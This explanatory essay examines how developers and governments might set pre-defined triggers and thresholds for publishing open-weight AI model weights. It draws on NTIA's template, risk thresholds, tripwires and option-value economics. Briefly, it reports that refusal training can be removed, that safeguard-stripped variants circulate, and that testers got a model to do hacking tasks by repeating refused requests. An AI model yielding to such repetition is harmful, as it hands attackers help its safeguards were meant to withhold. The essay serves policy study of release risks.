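# Decision triggers and measurable thresholds for releasing open-weight AI models

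## What is an open-weight release, and why is it hard to decide on?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through a service the developer controls, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Chinese companies make most of the strong open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 and GLM 5.3, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). After training a model, a developer must decide whether to publish its weights, and nobody can reverse a decision to publish. Decision triggers are a proposed way to make this choice by rule. Someone decides in advance what to measure, what level triggers action, who acts and what they do.

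The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a modern AI model as a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called its weight. During training, the network processes enormous amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. The final weights determine what the model can do. Producing them costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, but copying them costs almost nothing.

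People often call such models "open source", but this is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its code and a permissive licence, whereas most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code. Meta's Llama models also carry licence restrictions. Some companies that keep their weights private offer an intermediate form of access, letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) through the company's service.

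### What changes with a download

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers. The provider can therefore identify users, limit their use, watch for misuse and block access (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Release*). Someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't go through a provider. They can fine-tune the model on any examples, edit the weights directly, keep one version indefinitely and pass copies on.

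Anyone who downloads a model still needs hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, needs at least eight high-end graphics processors even in compressed form, which cost about $200,000 before servers. Renting the machines is often easier, and small models run on a personal computer. So most people cannot run a large open-weight model on their own computer, but the cost would hardly stop a well-funded criminal group.

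*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the protections that are lost when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can no longer monitor use, ban users, run classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), repair safeguards for everyone as weaknesses are found, or withdraw the model. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, remains in the weights, but anyone who has them can often train it away. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals without retraining it. When it refused some of their hacking tasks, they repeated the request a few times and it complied.

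In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, variants with their safeguards already removed, on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Most users have no wish to misuse a model, and Bengio and colleagues accept that many would lack the skill to strip its safeguards. They worry about the few who are highly motivated, who can use these variants instead of removing the safeguards themselves.

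In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The Commerce Department issued the order under its export-control powers, Fortune (2026) reported, and it covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 came back on July 1, according to The Free Press Journal. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could have taken down a download page, but every existing copy would have kept working.

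### What openness is good for

Customers could read the same episode as an argument for open weights. People who had built their work on Fable 5 lost access to it overnight through no fault of their own. A business that runs a downloaded model on its own machines does not face that risk, and no provider can change or retire its model.

Private hosting can matter just as much. When an intruder broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. It first tried closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own infrastructure and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log on the company's systems (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*,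 2026).

Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper than closed ones. AISI compared prices for two pairs of models, each with one closed and one open-weight model, on hacking tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. In the first pair, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices for their own hosted services, so an organisation that runs a model on its own hardware may pay more or less.

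The monetary value of adaptation is harder to estimate. Bengio and colleagues mention people who fine-tune open-weight models for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking, uses that a large provider may never support. A model on a local device also avoids the delay of contacting a data centre. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, for which even tens of milliseconds can be too long. Some research is also impossible without the weights, and AISI's own Model Transparency team relies on them for part of its safety work.

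The economic case for open weights rests on competition. In July 2026, many technology companies, including Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signers argue that open weights create competition in models, chips and applications, and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. Many of the signers sell products that would benefit, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong. Anthropic, which sells closed models and did not sign, agreed with much of the argument in a statement three days later and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

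The two sides disagree about security. The signers hold that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many people examining a model will find flaws that a single company would miss. Anthropic thinks that in some fields open models are at least as likely to favour attackers. It gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with common materials, while a defence would take years to build and distribute. The Hugging Face case is evidence for the signers' view, but it is a single case in computer security and tells us little about viruses. Neither side in this exchange wants a ban. Anthropic asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and the signers want protections tied to demonstrated harms.

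### Why the decision is hard

The first difficulty is that an open-weight release cannot be undone. Hugging Face or GitHub can delete a dangerous model from their sites, and Bengio and colleagues think this would stop many casual misusers. It would not stop determined ones, because somebody will have kept a copy or posted it elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Delaying a release means losing whatever good the model would have done in the meantime, but the developer can still publish it later.

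Release decisions are also hard because the harms that worry people most, such as a biological attack or the sabotage of a power grid, would be rare and slow to appear. Someone would have to obtain the model, strip its safeguards, make a plan and carry it out. A period without a catastrophe after a release is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release doubles the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%. The chance of a year without one falls only from 99% to 98%, and the chance of ten such years in a row falls from about 90% to 82%.

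Testing before release helps, but Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Some risks appear only once people use a model in ways its developer never thought of, or connect it to other systems. The developer of a closed model can at least watch this happen, but much of the use of an open-weight model is invisible to its developer. Özcan and colleagues fear that the dangers may become clear only after a major misuse. Much of the evidence needed to decide whether to release a model is therefore available only after its release.

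Bengio and colleagues call the general form of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends no particular policy in response. The dilemma is harder for open weights than for most AI products because the usual compromise, which is to launch a product, watch for problems and correct them, isn't available. It also recurs with each stronger model. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking skill by only four to seven months.

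### Deciding in advance: the river gauge

Towns on rivers have long dealt with a simpler version of this problem. A town might have a gauge a few miles upstream. After studying past floods, the council decides that when the water at the gauge reaches four metres, the duty officer will close the flood gates and warn every house near the bank.

The height of the water is the indicator, a quantity the town tracks because it bears on a specific risk. Four metres is the threshold, the level at which the decision is meant to change. Closing the gates and sending the warning is the response. A decision trigger links these three in advance and makes someone responsible for acting. Without a threshold, the officer would have a reading, but people would still have to argue during the emergency about whether to act on it. The threshold also needs a response, or reaching it changes nothing. The council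 will sometimes close the gates unnecessarily. It accepted this when it chose four metres rather than five, and it can revisit the number when no flood threatens.

For an AI model, the indicator might be how often the model completes a simulated attack on a company's network after testers have removed its safeguards. The threshold might be success in half of all attempts, and the response might be to withhold the weights and offer the model only as a hosted service. These values are illustrative. An indicator also need not be a number. For example, a panel of biologists could grade how much a model helps a novice, using a scale they set beforehand.

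The flood gauge comparison is imperfect in two ways. Engineers know fairly well which streets flood when the gauge shows four metres, but nobody knows nearly as well how much real harm follows from a given test score. The officer can also reopen the gates when the river falls, whereas a developer can't recall weights once they are published, so the trigger has to work before publication.

### Who decides today

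Developers mostly decide alone whether to release a model's weights. Özcan and colleagues describe how OpenAI handled gpt-oss, its open-weight release of August 2025. The company delayed the release for more safety tests, trained a copy of the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and published it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, went further with its Inkling model in 2026. It had four outside organisations test the model but made the final judgment itself, according to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). DeepSeek now requires an ethics committee drawn from its own teams to approve the release of its more capable models' weights, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.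 *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted industry standards for when or how to release advanced models openly.

Case-by-case judgement is difficult mostly because of its timing. By the time a developer has to decide how much risk is too much, it has spent a great deal of money on the model and its rivals are about to release theirs. If the developer wrote down a threshold a year earlier, outsiders can see whether it kept to that threshold. Developers can also benefit from thresholds set in advance when a government makes the decision. Anthropic complained that the June order gave no specific details of the security concern, and asked for a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Triggers have been proposed for reasons like these. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took up the proposal in a 2024 report, which a presidential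 order had requested the year before, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

A fixed rule can also set the wrong threshold. If the threshold is too low, the public needlessly loses useful models, and if it is too high, a dangerous release appears to have been approved as safe. Thinking Machines Lab prefers to choose, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports. This lets the company adjust as it learns, but it also lets the company decide what the evidence supports. Defenders of triggers can reply that thresholds may change too, if the change is made publicly and before the next model is awaiting release.

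## How does a pre-set trigger work, and where does its number come from?

Section 4.6 of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful open-weight models and send the president recommendations. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in 2024, drawing on 332 written comments and two public events. The order's term "dual-use foundation model" covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

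NTIA found too little evidence to justify either restricting open weights or promising never to restrict them. *Policy Approaches*, a chapter of its report, compares three courses. The government could restrict weights immediately, which might keep some dangerous tools from criminals and hostile states. But this would slow safety research and could push developers abroad, and other countries might publish similar models anyway. The government could instead leave developers alone, or even subsidise openness. That would burden companies least, but officials would learn less about the risks as they developed.

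NTIA preferred to monitor open-weight models and prepare to act, though it conceded that this would cost public money and put new duties on companies. It did not want to restrict the models first, partly because researchers learn about them by using them. A ban would cut off much of the evidence needed to judge whether it was right.

### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA's *Recommendations*, the report's main policy chapter, divides the monitoring into three steps. In the first, officials collect evidence by auditing models, supporting research and keeping a portfolio of specific risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk has one or more leading indicators (measurements that show what open-weight models will soon be able to do), a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. An indicator can be technical, such as a new ability in AI agents, or social, such as how easily people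 can buy a material needed for a weapon.

Officials then compare each indicator with its threshold. They also track how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, a period NTIA calls the "policymaking runway". NTIA warned them not to rely on a model's size. The order's definition covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, but by the time of the report, Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion, outscored the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

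In the last step, the government considers intervening if the indicators cross their thresholds and the added risks substantially outweigh the added benefits. It might stop a developer from publishing weights but allow a hosted service. It might instead leave the model unrestricted and act elsewhere, for instance by restricting a dangerous material or improving the filters that catch fraudulent emails.

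NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks, and that under the plan, evidence for a restriction might come only after a dangerous model existed.

The new administration rescinded the order on January 20, 2025 (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). NTIA's recommendations had never been binding, so there was nothing in them to repeal. But the rescission removed the order's provision for collecting developers' safety-test results, which NTIA had counted as progress towards a better evidence base. There is no clear public sign that any agency went on to build the portfolio of indicators and thresholds, so the plan is useful mainly as a design.

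### One risk, from evidence to response

The report ends with a template that applies the plan to a single risk, that AI models will let more people make a weapon. It has two indicators, each with four grades. One is the expertise a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to that of an average adult. The other is where that person can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier down to a local shop. Each pair of grades leads to a cell in a grid, and the cell holds one or more of four responses:

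- 0: do nothing.
- 1: restrict open weights, and access to closed models, for specific classes of model.
- 2: restrict access to specific materials.
- 3: put security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models with certain data, such as biological or chemical data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
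| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The web version, NTIA's *Appendix*, numbers the responses 1 to 4, but its grid uses 0 to 3, so a reader who followed the list would think that 1 meant doing nothing. The numbering must start at 0, as it does in the full report, because in NTIA's example of a person with a master's degree and a supplier under no legal restrictions, the grid shows "1 or 2", which NTIA explains as restricting models and restricting materials.

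To reach that cell, assessors would first test leading open and closed models by trying to misuse them. Experts on the weapon would judge how much the models helped, what equipment a builder would need, and whether a model could suggest substitutes that are easier to buy. Suppose they conclude that someone with a master's degree could now succeed, using materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restrictions. The agency in charge should then consider restricting that class of models or the materials, though it may recommend neither.

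The response depends on how tightly the material is controlled as well as on the model. If the government licensed the material's sellers and buyers, the same model in the same hands would fall in the bottom row, where the response is to do nothing. If a later model could guide a hobbyist through the work, the response in the bottom row would be to restrict models, presumably because the materials are already under tight control. Restricting models is an option in 11 of the grid's 16 cells and the only option in two. NTIA meant the grid to illustrate a process and did not propose its entries as real thresholds.

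### What a complete trigger has to specify

The template shows how a reading leads to a response, but a working trigger needs more detail. Whoever writes one has to settle nine things in advance.

| Part | Question to settle | NTIA's template |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What do we track? | Two graded scales |
| Measurement method | Who tests what, and how hard do they try? | In outline: attempted misuse and expert judgement |
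| Threshold | Which reading changes the decision? | Illustrative grades only |
| Margin for error | How far short of the danger point do we act? | Missing |
| Decision-maker | Who has to act? | An agency, not named |
| Deadline | How soon after the reading? | Missing |
| Response | What does the decision-maker do? | A menu, from which the agency may choose nothing |
| Review date | When do we reconsider the numbers? | Missing, though assessors keep their information current |
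| Default | What happens if the evidence is missing? | Missing |

A margin of safety matters because tests can easily miss a capability. If a model completes a dangerous task one time in ten on average, a tester who runs only ten trials has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of seeing it fail every time. Raman and colleagues recommend that thresholds include a margin for this uncertainty, and they would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds soon than wait for better data.

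Deadlines and defaults matter especially for open weights because a developer can publish while an agency is still deliberating. The template has neither, but the rest of the report implies a default. NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" before any restriction on access, so a developer may publish when that evidence is missing, even if it is missing because the risk could not be measured. Holding back every untested model would also have a drawback, because most of those models would be harmless.

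### Working back from a tolerable risk

One way to set the threshold is to decide how much harm is tolerable and work backwards, as other industries do. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats the risk of a member of the public dying as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call such limits risk thresholds, which combine how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

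A risk threshold for AI might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a certain amount of damage. No test of a model measures this directly, so Koessler and colleagues suggest using the risk threshold to set a capability threshold, a level of ability that testers can check for. An analyst traces the steps from a model's abilities to the harm, estimates the risk at each level of ability, and finds the level at which the risk would exceed the limit.

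Suppose a government will accept an increase of at most 1 percentage point in the yearly chance of a serious biological attack, and analysts expect 20 attempts a year by people using the model. The model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. Because a real attack is harder than a laboratory exercise, the threshold in a laboratory test can be higher. If only one in 50 people who complete a harmless version of the work could carry out a real attack, the laboratory threshold is 50 times higher, a 2.5-point rise in the success rate. A trial with a few dozen volunteers could not reliably detect such a small difference. If the analysts should have expected 200 attempts, the correct laboratory threshold was 0.25 points.

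This sensitivity to guesses is the main argument against relying on risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and add that a company subject to a risk threshold has an incentive to produce low estimates. Someone also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, which is hard for a technology with so many uses.

Koessler and colleagues still see good reasons to set a tolerable level of risk in advance. A company that has done so will find it harder to persuade itself later that whatever its new model does is acceptable. It can also change its safety measures as better ones appear, because it has committed to a level of risk rather than a particular measure. Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.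 They would use training compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. They consider regulators, not companies, the most legitimate judges of how much risk is too much.

### Naming a capability that should prompt action

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains a kind of promise that several AI companies had begun to make. The developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, it will put certain protections in place, and will delay the model if they are not ready. Karnofsky calls this capability a tripwire.

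In the worked example, a malicious person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

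A developer that publishes the weights cannot meet either condition, at least with current technology. Karnofsky therefore sees a case for a rule against releasing such a model openly, but does not insist on it, because open models can also bring especially large benefits. Some risks might justify better security for a closed model without justifying giving up an open one. So the threshold for publishing weights may need to differ from the threshold for protecting a closed model, even for the same capability.

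In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes criteria for choosing which capabilities should serve as tripwires. Each should be a capability that could plausibly cause harm and that models might acquire fairly soon. Protections against it should be hard to build, since a developer can add easy ones when it needs them. The description should be specific enough to guide a test. The possible damage should be very large, with either a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defences after early cases, before losses grew that large. Karnofsky lists six capabilities, including advising a non-expert on a chemical or biological weapon, greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of serious software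 flaws, and automating AI research.

The dollar figures show that Karnofsky's approach also depends on a judgement about tolerable risk. Raman and colleagues also observe that capability thresholds can imply an unstated risk tolerance. Koessler and colleagues would make that judgement explicit, but Karnofsky's method lets a developer adopt a rule now and improve the reasoning later. It also makes agreement easier, because people who think a dangerous capability is close can expect the tripwire to trigger protections soon, and people who think it is decades away can expect the tripwire to require little beyond testing.

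Developers need a test to apply a phrase like "substantial chance". Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For the weapons example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Such a test would be slow and expensive, so testers would mostly use cheaper ones that any model able to pass the limit eval should also pass. A model that fails the cheaper tests probably lacks the capability. If a model passes the limit eval, Karnofsky thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the capability, and act accordingly.

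Developers can also leave a "buffer" by acting when tests suggest a model is close to the tripwire. Even so, Karnofsky doubts that testing will ever fully rule out a dangerous capability. The approach also suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

### Putting a number on the form of release

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to calculate how much the risk changes when a developer publishes a model's weights. For each type of cyberattack, they estimate the yearly harm as

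N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. They estimate how much harm AI adds and total it across all types of attack. Then they multiply by a number for the form of release, with an ordinary hosted service set at 1. Open weights get the highest multiplier because people can change a downloaded model freely and build it into automated tools.

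| Form of release | Exposure multiplier | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Hosted service open to the public | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Hosted service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Hosted service for vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The harm figures are for a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Some multipliers are ranges because the safeguards work better against some attackers than others. An unskilled criminal will rarely pass an identity check, for example, but a government's agents can pose as ordinary customers.

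Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with a limit of $1 billion. The figure comes from California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk, although the law counts damage from a single incident and they count damage over a whole year. The limit is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion, so an acceptable form of release would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of a public service's level. On these figures, vetted access would meet the limit, but open weights would far exceed it.

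Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that few of their inputs are measurements. They start from a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also use a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. They assume the multipliers, including the 2 for open weights, as well as how the $500 billion divides among ten types of attack and how many more attacks AI would cause. They leave out any help that AI gives defenders. For the chance of completing a network attack, they use the 60% from the test, but multiplying their estimates for the separate stages gives 8.4%.

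The calculation also distinguishes poorly between models. Even for a model that never completes the simulated attack, it gives about $49.9 billion of added harm with public access, because most of the total comes from an assumed growth in phishing and other common crimes. With open weights, such a model would be far above the $1 billion limit whether the multiplier was 1, 2 or 10, so a developer could not use the limit to decide which models to withhold. The calculation also compares each model with a world without AI, so it does not show the marginal risk, which is what a release adds to the models and tools people already have.

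Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at all, rather than basing the trigger on the dollar figures. Before any trials, testers would fix how many to run, the software and a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). The budget matters because models succeed more often when they can use more tokens. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack, so Anterola and colleagues regard the first completions as a real change in capability.

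To avoid acting on a fluke, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This gives less protection than it seems to, because with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, a single completion is enough to meet that requirement. If they had required the lower end of a 95% interval to be above 5%, a model would have needed three completions in ten trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with two, would have stayed below the threshold, and Mythos Preview, with six, would have crossed it. They preferred zero because they would have had to defend a figure such as 5%.

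The proposal is more precise than NTIA's template about what to measure and how. But no authority can enforce it across companies, and the term "enhanced safeguards" leaves unclear whether a developer may publish the weights. Anterola and colleagues could not justify any numerical threshold for biological weapons, because no validated test covers the whole path from novice to weapon and past attacks are too rare to give a useful base rate. A government that wanted a biological trigger today would have to set the threshold by expert judgement, which makes the margin for error and the default especially important.

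## Should release wait when the evidence is inconclusive?

A developer whose model is untested, or whose test results are ambiguous, still has to publish the weights or hold them back. In the economics paper *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied this kind of choice using a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public woodland. Planners unsure of a forest's future value usually average the possible values, weighted by their probabilities, and compare the average with the value of the road. Henry proved that this method leads planners to make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not risk-averse.

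Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar result the same year. The usual method goes wrong because it treats the decision as now or never. Planners who keep the forest this year can still cut it down next year, when they may know more, but cutting it down is irreversible. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own, called quasi-option value, which OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Delay has no such value if nobody will know more next year.

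The 1974 result applies to all-or-nothing choices. Economists later disagreed about whether it also covers choices of degree, such as how much of a forest to clear. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that it usually does. The dispute matters little for a single model, since a developer either publishes its weights or doesn't.

### A worked example

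Suppose a developer has just finished a model. The numbers in this example are invented. Publishing the weights brings society 10 units of benefit a year for two years, after which the model is obsolete. There is a 15% chance that the model is dangerous, and publishing a dangerous model in either year causes 100 units of harm. The developer can publish now, never publish, or spend the first year on tests and then decide.

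| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never publish | | 0 |
| Publish now | 20 − 0.15 × 100 | 5 |
| Wait a year for a perfect test | 0.85 × 10 | 8.5 |
| Wait a year for an imperfect test | 0.765 × 10 − 0.03 × 90 | 4.95 |

A developer that considers only publishing now or never will compare an expected value of 5 units with 0 and publish. Waiting is better if the test is perfect. The developer gives up the first year's benefit and, if the model proves dangerous, the second year's as well, an expected loss of 11.5 units. But waiting avoids 15 units of expected harm, so its expected value is 3.5 units higher than that of publishing now.

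The OECD would call this 3.5 the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, measure it differently, as the amount that the coming information adds to the value of holding back. That is 8.5 here, because a developer that held back in the first year and had no test would do best never to publish. They describe it as a shadow tax. If someone who ignores the possibility of learning subtracts 8.5 from the value of immediate release, that value falls from 5 to −3.5, and the person correctly waits. They also warn that an analyst who has already included the option of waiting, as the table does, would count this value twice by adding a further bonus for caution.

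The option to wait also lowers the risk a developer should accept. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, publishing beats never publishing when 20 − 100p > 0, which means p is below 20%. Publishing beats waiting for a perfect test only when 20 − 100p > 10(1 − p), which means p is below about 11%. A developer that ignores the option to wait will therefore publish too early when p is between about 11% and 20%.

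Below 11%, the developer should publish at once, even though it can never take the weights back. According to Fisher and Hanemann, Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, and that the decision-maker should then weigh those benefits against the costs as usual, so an irreversible action can still be justified. Their result doesn't favour a permanent ban either. The OECD points out that waiting is always better than committing to permanent preservation if the information could later favour development. For a model, this supports a pause with a review date over a ban without one.

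The last row of the table replaces the perfect test with one that catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. There is now a 76.5% chance that the model is safe and the test clears it, and a 3% chance that it is dangerous and the test misses it. Waiting avoids 12 units of expected harm but gives up 12.05 units of benefit, so it no longer has an advantage. The test is useful, but not accurate enough to justify a year's delay. This example doesn't show how well real tests perform, but it does show that waiting is worthwhile only if it provides good information.

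### How long, and at what cost?

The example assumes that testing takes a year. If the same imperfect test took three months, the developer would lose only 2.5 units of benefit before deciding, and waiting would be worth about 10.9 units, more than twice as much as publishing at once. A faster test can therefore matter as much as a more accurate one. A government that wants developers to wait for test results has good reason to pay for laboratories and staff to speed up the testing.

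Delay also loses more of the benefit when most of it would come early. Suppose 15 of the 20 units of benefit come in the first year and 5 in the second, because better models soon replace this one. Publishing now is still worth 5 units, but waiting a year for a perfect test is worth only 4.25.

The answer also depends on the size of the harm. With the original benefits and a perfect test, waiting is better only if the harm is above about 77 units. Someone who thinks it would be 60 should publish now, and someone who thinks it would be 1,000 should wait even if the chance of danger is only 2%. The OECD describes a similar finding from a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests were worth to the rest of the world. For AI,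 people who disagree about whether to wait may simply disagree about how bad a disaster would be.

Waiting can help even when no test result is coming, because it gives other people time to prepare. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give safety research, vaccines and new legal rules as examples of such preparation. In the worked example, a year's delay without any test would be better than immediate release only if preparation cut the harm by more than two-thirds. A reduction that large would be hard to achieve in one year, though it may be realistic for some kinds of harm.

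Delaying release can also have irreversible consequences. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that happens while governments wait for better science is irreversible too. Supporters of open weights similarly fear that if foreign developers become the standard suppliers while American developers wait, the Americans may not win users back.

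### When the evidence comes only from release

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, where information arrives whether or not anyone acts, from dependent learning, where acting produces the information. For example, an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is oil off the California coast. If people can learn only by developing, the case for some development now is stronger. But Fisher and Hanemann doubt that most environmental decisions involve dependent learning. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down.

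Much of the evidence on open-weight models is available without publishing them. Testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model guides a novice through difficult biological work, but not what thousands of strangers will think of doing with it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises a study by the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that some harms, such as AI replacing workers, are hard to assess without real deployment, so slowing down makes little sense. He qualifies this where deployment is irreversible, because people may then learn of a harm they can no longer fix.

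Even with dependent learning, where information comes only from development, the amount of development needed matters. An exploratory well takes up only a small part of an oil field, but a developer can't release a set of weights on a similarly small scale, because one download can be copied any number of times. The developer has to experiment with something else, such as a hosted version of the model or a weaker model in the same family. Publishing one model can still inform its decision about the next.

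In Koh and Sanguanmoo's mathematical model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back. It learns by scaling up, which is risky, and by waiting, which delays the gains. The regulator may know less than the firm, and the firm gives too little weight to harm or too much to success. An "adaptive speed limit" caps how far the technology may advance in each period, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this limit gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows and wants within the model's assumptions. If the firm goes more slowly than the cap allows because it fears bad news later, society also benefits from that caution.

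They also prove that the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would still have reason to follow at every later stage. This is useful for triggers because a rule written in advance does little if officials will want to abandon it when it applies. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, likewise find that when society can learn about a technology's risks over time, it should adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster.

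Nobody can cap the use of an open-weight model after publication. A speed limit would therefore have to restrict how much more capable each new open-weight model may be than the last, so that people could see the effects of one increase before the next. This would work only if the effects appeared quickly, and the worst effects may take longer.

### The developer's incentives

The example so far assumes that the developer wants what is best for society. Suppose instead that it receives all the benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm. Publishing now is then worth 18.5 units to the developer, while waiting for a perfect test is worth only 8.5. It gains by publishing immediately no matter how likely the model is to be dangerous. With open-weight models, most of the benefit, like most of the harm, goes to people other than the developer. But the developer still has no particular reason to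 weigh the two as society would.

Competition makes it even harder for a developer to wait. If a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model, waiting prevents much less harm. The public also loses less, because people can use the competitor's model instead, but the developer may lose its customers. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, conclude that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. This is a reason for a common rule, provided it covers enough of the competitors. A rule that binds only the more careful developers could leave the public with much the same danger and fewer good models.

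### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the party that bears the burden of proof loses. The model therefore stays private if the developer bears the burden, but the developer may publish it if the government does.

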